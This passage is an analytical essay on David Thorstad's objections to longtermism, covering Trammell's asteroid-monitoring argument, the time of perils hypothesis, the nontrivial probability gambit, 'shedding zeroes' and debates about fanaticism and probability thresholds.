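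If AI safety did clear the bar by preventing extinction, however, it would almost certainly be a swamping option too, because it would also preserve everyone who comes later. Even 10¹³ future lives is more than a thousand times the present population. Someone who accepts the near-term case can avoid this result only by expecting a very short future, or by supposing that the disasters in question would kill many people without ending humanity. Thorstad does not accept the near-term case, because he doubts that the work reduces the risk enough.

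He also thinks that the focus on extinction has taken over the term "AI safety" and makes it harder to get money and attention for present harms, such as the military use of AI and the theft of information by foreign governments.

### Trammell's objection

Suppose Thorstad is right about AI. A donor can still give to asteroid tracking. In May 2025 the economist Philip Trammell made this the basis of an objection, in the discussion under Mathers's post. He argued that Greaves and MacAskill had answered *The scope of longtermism* before Thorstad wrote it. They had named two organizations, the Planetary Society and the B612 Foundation, that work on the asteroid threat and accept donations of any size. Trammell's argument has two premises:

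1. Giving to GiveWell's top charity is the way to do the most good in the short term.
2. Giving to one of the asteroid organizations does more than twice as much good as that, nearly all of it in the long term.

It follows that in every decision about where to give money, the best option does most of its good in the long term. The factor of two means that if the top charity does one unit of short-term good, the best option must do more than two units in total, at most one of which can be short-term. Thorstad's definition also requires the best option to be near-best for the long term. A factor of two does not guarantee that, but a large enough advantage would.

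The commenter titotal replied with Thorstad's point that his objections apply more strongly to other efforts to reduce existential risk. Trammell called this a non-sequitur because anyone with a dollar to give can give it to asteroid monitoring, even if that cause is a special case.

Karthik Tadepalli asked why longtermists don't then give all their money to asteroid monitoring. He thought they were defending their spending on AI with a case built on different premises. Trammell answered that almost all longtermists think some other options are better. Greaves and MacAskill chose asteroid monitoring because its impact is "low but relatively precise", so that even people who doubt those other options could accept the conclusion. Trammell said he was defending neither AI safety work nor longtermism, only claiming that Thorstad's argument had already been answered.

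Another commenter, David T (not Thorstad), disputed the second premise. He argued that if AI poses a serious near-term risk, as most longtermists believe, asteroid monitoring might run for only three decades before AI either ended humanity or made human telescopes unnecessary. He also suggested that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money, and that a donation to a non-profit may achieve less than the first large government programme did. Trammell called the points about AI risk and funding "perfectly reasonable" reasons to reject the premise, but said that Thorstad's paper does not make them.

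Trammell is right that one such option is enough for a decision to count, wherever that option is available. In his final paper, Thorstad drops his earlier concession about philanthropists who can give to any cause, but he doesn't show why they shouldn't simply fund asteroid detection.

The second premise is much less secure than the claim about Congress, because the survey has already removed most of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill put the remaining chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid striking in the next century at 1 in 150 million, and the cost of finding any that remain undetected at up to $1.2 billion. By their figures, $100 spent on that search now does about 1/1,700 as much good as $100 spent on the original survey. Spending $100 now saves 0.3 lives if there are 10¹⁸ future lives to protect and 0.00003 if there are 10¹⁴, while $100 of bed nets saves 0.025.

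Bed nets and asteroid detection therefore break even at about 10¹⁷ future lives, and Trammell's factor of two requires about twice that, so the 10¹⁶ that made the original survey cost-effective is not enough. Newberry puts the cost of the remaining work at under $1,800 per life with only 10¹⁴ future lives, but this assumes that every large impact would cause extinction and every detected one could be avoided. Restoring the 1% and one-in-twenty chances raises the cost to about $3.6 million per life.

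A donation today may not go towards finding the largest asteroids. Dreier (2023), writing for the Planetary Society, describes the objects of concern as about 140 metres wide, far below the size at which NASA classes an asteroid as catastrophic. Finding these smaller asteroids may be well worth the money, but mainly because it would benefit people alive in the next century or so.

Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of the number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, far above the 10¹⁷ threshold. With 10²⁴ future lives, asteroid detection would be about 12 million times as effective as bed nets, and Trammell's conclusion would hold unless David T's objections reduced that benefit almost to nothing. The dispute about donors then depends on whether it is credible to expect so many future lives.

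Even if it is, Trammell's conclusion covers only decisions in which asteroid monitoring is an option. A health official choosing between two malaria programmes can't fund a telescope instead. The number of decisions is also a poor guide to the amount of money involved, which Greaves and Tarsney treat as a separate question. If $1.2 billion would pay to find the remaining asteroids, asteroid monitoring could be where millions of people should give their next dollar, yet a small fraction of what they give would fully fund it.

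Tadepalli and David T have a stronger case about AI. Trammell's argument doesn't depend on AI safety work being effective, so it isn't evidence that such work is effective. Longtermists who prioritize AI safety believe it does more good than asteroid monitoring, and they need evidence about AI to support that belief.

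## A small chance of a vast future

A longtermist can admit that the evidence about AI safety is poor and still think it is the best cause to fund. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity, if it survives this century, will have an enormous and very safe future. One per cent of an enormous number is still enormous, so work that makes survival slightly more likely could be worth more than any short-term good. Longtermists apply this reasoning especially to AI because many of them consider it the largest danger of the coming decades.

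But surviving this century gains little if every later one is just as dangerous, as Thorstad argued about AI safety.

### Why the time of perils matters

Thorstad gives the arithmetic behind this in *High risk, low reward*, a paper for the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same existential risk r, and a catastrophe ends everything. The expected value of the world is then

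v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that is only four centuries' worth of value. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r in expectation, since it secures this century and a chance at the later ones. The cut is therefore worth

f·r × v/r = f·v.

The level of risk cancels out, because a higher risk means there is more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to gain by removing it. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than the value of one century.

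That can still be a lot. Suppose a century contains ten billion lives, and Greaves and MacAskill are right that $1 billion of AI safety work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If the total risk is 20%, the work cuts it by 1 part in 20,000, which is worth 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, about half what it costs to save a life with bed nets. But a two-to-one advantage is far from astronomical, and any serious doubt about the 1 in 100,000 figure would erase it.

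Thorstad tries several ways to make the result larger. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half as much as the present century instead of a tenth. Cutting the risk by 90% in every future century is worth 45 centuries. He concludes that the best hope for longtermists who think risk is high is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk will soon fall very low and stay there for a very long time.

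If risk falls from 20% to 0.002% per century after this century, survivors can expect about 50,000 more centuries. The same cut is then worth 0.2f × 50,000v, or 10,000 f·v. Someone unsure whether risk will fall should average this with f·v, the cut's value if risk stays at 20%.

| Credence that risk will fall | Value of the cut | Cost per life, on the AI figures above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 f·v | $0.20 |
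| 10% | 1,001 f·v | $2 |
| 1% | 101 f·v | $20 |
| 0.1% | 11 f·v | $180 |
| 0.01% | 2 f·v | $1,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.1 f·v | $1,800 |

So the defence works at a credence of 1%. The possible fall in risk adds little only if the credence is below about 1 in 10,000.

Risk also has to fall soon. Thorstad calculates that if it eventually drops from 20% to 0.01%, a 10% cut today is worth 160 centuries when the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 27 when it lasts ten, and a tenth of a century when it lasts fifty. In the last case, humanity will almost certainly die out before reaching safety. Relapses also lower the value of a cut, with the 10,000 f·v shrinking to about 900 if one century in every thousand is as dangerous as the present one.

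### Will the risk fall?

People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Thorstad points out that this seems to imply the danger will grow as technology advances, unless humanity learns to manage it.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. A decision-maker for a united world would therefore care about at most twenty times as many people as one of these countries does, which is far less than the drop in risk requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a well-run society would move labour into safety until risk approached zero. Thorstad rates this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come from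 technology, not consumption. He also doubts that societies will spend the optimal amount on safety, since most of the benefits go to other countries and later generations.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap, since the best-known reply to him relies on AI. In the discussion under Mathers's post, Ryan Greenblatt pointed to a 2022 comment by Carl Shulman on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* page quotes the comment's seven reasons for expecting existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilization would stop biological threats. Neutral countries could survive a nuclear winter, local production would let supply chains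 recover, and space colonies would survive disasters on Earth. AI systems that share human aims would block hostile ones and enforce treaties for billions of years. Shulman thinks such a low-risk state is more than 50% likely, and argues that a conclusion like Thorstad's requires over 99% confidence that it will never come.

Most of the seven reasons remove one danger each, so nearly all of them must hold for the future to be safe. If each had an independent 80% chance, all seven would hold about 21% of the time. They are probably not independent, because sufficiently capable and reliable AI would help with most of them. Either way, the probability is far above 1 in 10,000, but the comment mostly asserts that these developments will happen, with little argument.

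A commenter in the same thread doubted that friendly AI could fend off every attack, and guessed that hostile AI alone might pose a risk of 1–5% per century. The cut is worth only 4 f·v at a 5% risk and 20 f·v at 1%. Someone answered that a hostile system would face trillions of law-abiding ones, and that later risk would be nearer one in a million per century. This figure excludes the possibility that our world is a simulation that could be switched off, which the person who gave the figure calls "a hole in the argument".

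*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad, gives a simpler reason to expect extinction risk to decline at least somewhat. Nuclear war remains a danger as long as the weapons exist, but humanity may face the danger from superintelligent AI only once. Assuming a constant risk therefore looks too pessimistic, though the other risks remain.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

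In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) turns the appeal to small chances into a general rule. He argues that a best guess about the future is a poor guide to expected value, because even if a low-stakes model deserves 99% credence, the remaining 1% can still determine the expected value. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that every high-stakes model is "vanishingly" unlikely, or that an equally large possibility on the other side cancels it. Chappell applies this rule to Thorstad, who had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and its supporting arguments "inconclusive".

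Thorstad answered on 26 December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. He thinks claims such as the time of perils hypothesis are implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for them. In his view, defenders who use the gambit dispute neither point, but assign the claim a modest probability and observe that the expected value is still huge.

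One of Thorstad's objections is that anyone can invent rival scenarios. Pascal's Wager is the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite, and critics reply that some other god might punish believers. Thorstad's equivalent is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that nobody should respond by inventing a cheerful scenario to offset it, because the plausibility of each scenario is what matters.

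Chappell had already allowed for scenarios that cancel, and he doesn't find the carols remotely as credible as the time of perils. The commenter TFD argued further that one large positive term doesn't settle even the sign of an expected value, because several moderate negative terms could outweigh it. Chappell replied that a 1% chance of enormous stakes counts heavily by itself, though other possibilities might offset it, and that people who cannot model every future need a rule of thumb. They can use the rule to decide where to look, but they still have to consider the bad futures, which raises the washing-out problem again.

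Thorstad's other objection is that strong claims start with very low probabilities, especially when several must be true together. Longtermists need a version of the hypothesis in which risk is now perhaps 10–20% per century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for a million years or more. The largest estimates also depend on huge populations and a low probability of bad outcomes. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that all these claims together deserve a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

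He is right that most detailed scenarios must have low probabilities, since at most a hundred incompatible scenarios can have 1% each. But this doesn't show which ones should lose out. Mathers, though "far from sure" that Thorstad is wrong about the hypothesis, gave four reasons for thinking the carols a poor comparison:

- The carol scenario is much more specific. It resembles predicting a crate-stacking robot called Carol on Mars in 2120, where the time of perils resembles predicting cars there.
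- Longtermists have argued at length that risk is high now, so that part of the hypothesis doesn't depend on its starting probability. Nobody argues for the carols.
- People want to avoid disasters and will probably go on wanting to, so they may deliberately make the future safe. Mathers considers this the most important difference.
- The carols strike everyone as silly at once, and the time of perils doesn't.

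The third reason does give evidence for the hypothesis, though only for a fall in risk and not for one of any particular size.

In a comment on Chappell's essay, tobycrisford pointed out that either side can look overconfident. Giving the time of perils a probability of 10⁻²⁰ sounds absurdly confident, but someone who gives it 10% and expects risk to halve every century may have to put the risk in the hundredth century at about 10⁻¹⁸, which sounds just as overconfident.

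The commenter withdrew this objection after realizing that the expected length of the future has no limit even if risk falls only in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of the century. That concession was too quick, because the expected length grows extremely slowly as more centuries are counted. If the risks in successive centuries are 1/5, 1/6, 1/7 and so on, and humanity can last at most a billion years, cutting this century's risk is worth only about 15 f·v. If the value of each century also grows in proportion to time, it is worth about ten million f·v. A gradual decline in risk therefore supports astronomical value only when combined with a claim that the value of each century grows.

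### "Probably false" and "negligible"

Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used the 1% figure to illustrate an argument about averaging over models, and had not tried to persuade anyone who thought the true figure was negligible. He argued that a hypothesis can decide the matter even if it is probably false, so Thorstad had based his paper's conclusion on the wrong question.

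Thorstad replied that his academic readers know uncertainty matters. He left them to decide how unlikely the hypothesis was because his arguments didn't support a particular number. In his experience, referees more often reject his papers for taking longtermist claims too seriously. Chappell answered that he had never asked for a personal probability, only for the paper to say that the question is whether the probability is negligible. Mathers at first thought Thorstad obviously understood this. After rereading the paper, he agreed that it doesn't clearly say so, but he still doubted that Thorstad had made the mistake.

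Chappell has the stronger argument here. A hypothesis with a credence of 10% is probably false, but in the example above that credence still makes the cut a thousand times more valuable. Thorstad needs a credence of about 1 in 10,000 or lower to reach his conclusion by this argument alone. Mathers named the same figure as the point below which he would probably disagree with Thorstad.

Thorstad and Chappell also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad wants "extensive argument" before anyone gives a strong claim a nontrivial probability. Chappell says this unfairly favors one side, because reasonable people differ about which claims are implausible, and he finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme. He cites Shulman's case as a reasonable basis for his view. A probability of one in a billion needs support just as 1% does, and so far the published arguments for either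 are thin.

### Shedding zeroes

Thorstad doesn't need this objection to defeat longtermism on its own, because his book *Beyond Longtermism*, still a manuscript in December 2025, will combine many objections. He told Into AI Safety that most critics look for a single fatal flaw and have to make very strong claims to find one. He prefers a set of overlapping objections that many people could accept, followed by a case for short- and medium-term alternatives. He calls this strategy "shedding zeroes" because each objection removes some orders of magnitude from the value of longtermist options. Each time a longtermist answers an objection by appealing to a small chance, the remaining value shrinks further.

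His post quotes an estimate by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. Take Nick Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future people, give it a 0.01% chance of being right, and 10⁴⁸ remain in expectation. Reducing existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ then adds 10²⁸ lives. Each further 1% discount removes two zeroes, so fourteen of them leave a single life:

10²⁸ × (10⁻²)¹⁴ = 1.

Thorstad jokes that playing the gambit twice in a week is "how you go bankrupt", but two such discounts would still leave 10²⁴ lives. The number of discounts a longtermist can accept depends on how many future lives they initially assume. On Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate, if there are 10⁴⁸ future lives, $1 billion of safety work remains better than bed nets after its value is cut to 1% eighteen times in a row. With 10²⁴ lives it remains better after six such cuts, and with 10¹⁶ after only two. The argument from "best" to "obligatory"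 can withstand fewer cuts because it needs safety work to be better by a wide margin.

Multiplying discounts is correct when a good outcome requires several things to be true at once, but each probability must assume that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose lasting safety has a 1% chance, and so does a vast population. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000. But space settlement could produce both, and if a vast population has a 50% chance given lasting safety, the chance of both is 1 in 200. Multiplying 1% by 1% would then understate that chance by a factor of 50.

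By contrast, having separate routes to the same outcome makes it more likely. If a treaty, AI or space settlement could each make humanity safe on its own, the chance of safety is the sum of their chances, less any overlap. Ten mutually exclusive routes with a 1% chance each give a total chance of 10%. A fair estimate has to include both the conditions that critics of longtermism tend to list and the routes that its defenders tend to list.

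Bentham's Bulldog also argues that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected number infinite. Discounts cannot reduce an infinite value, however many are applied. This is awkward for Thorstad because he is sympathetic to fanaticism. In *High risk, low reward* he notes that humanity can reach only a finite region of space and that infinite decision theory is too unsettled to support practical conclusions. The possibility of infinite suffering is a further problem, since adding it to infinite happiness leaves the total undefined.

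### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Thorstad treats the rejection of fanaticism only as a further problem for longtermists trying to persuade people who reject it. Such people may ignore any probability below some threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of about 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in two quadrillion. Monton's paper defends ignoring tiny probabilities, although Thorstad's post describes it as a defence of fanaticism.

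Greaves and MacAskill reply that reducing existential risk doesn't depend on such tiny chances, at least for society as a whole. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody calls them fanatics. A 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe is ten times larger than that and twenty billion times larger than Monton's threshold. Thorstad answers that a vast future requires other things to go right as well. Six further 1% discounts would be enough:

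10⁻⁵ × (10⁻²)⁶ = 10⁻¹⁷.

For someone who gives $1,000 and counts only the effect of that gift, the initial chance is 10⁻¹¹, and three discounts are enough.

Thorstad includes doubts about moral theories among these discounts. That is questionable, because Monton's threshold applies to the chances of outcomes, and doubting a moral theory doesn't make human survival less likely. If only doubts about the world count, the probability longtermists rely on is less likely to fall below the threshold.

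In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that even people who doubt fanaticism should mostly act on it, because the stakes are much higher if it is true. But this argument weighs moral theories by expected value, and someone who ignores tiny probabilities could also refuse to weigh theories that way.

Thresholds also have problems. Someone who starts with a certain benefit could repeatedly trade it for one that is a thousand times larger but 1% less likely. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 3,500 of them the probability falls below Monton's threshold. Someone who follows his rule must refuse one of these trades, even though it looks just like the one before. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that avoiding fanaticism means either treating such similar choices inconsistently or being absurdly sensitive to tiny differences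 in probability. Avoiding fanaticism can also make the right choice depend on remote events that the choice cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas similarly argue that any theory must sometimes give up a sure good for a minuscule chance of a huge one, or pass up enormous gains to avoid a minuscule extra risk, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

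Risk aversion is another way to depart from expected value, and Thorstad has discussed it in two blog posts. Richard Pettigrew argues that adding risk aversion to longtermism could make hastening extinction look better than preventing it, because a long future might contain vast misery and a sufficiently cautious person would give that possibility great weight. Nikhil Venkatesh and Kacper Kowalczyk reply that even considerable risk aversion doesn't justify hastening extinction. They also dispute Pettigrew's view that the choice should reflect the risk attitudes of the people it affects, particularly future people, whose existence depends on what we choose. Thorstad liked Pettigrew's argument but doubted that risk aversion alone should outweigh a difference of fifteen orders of magnitude in expected value.
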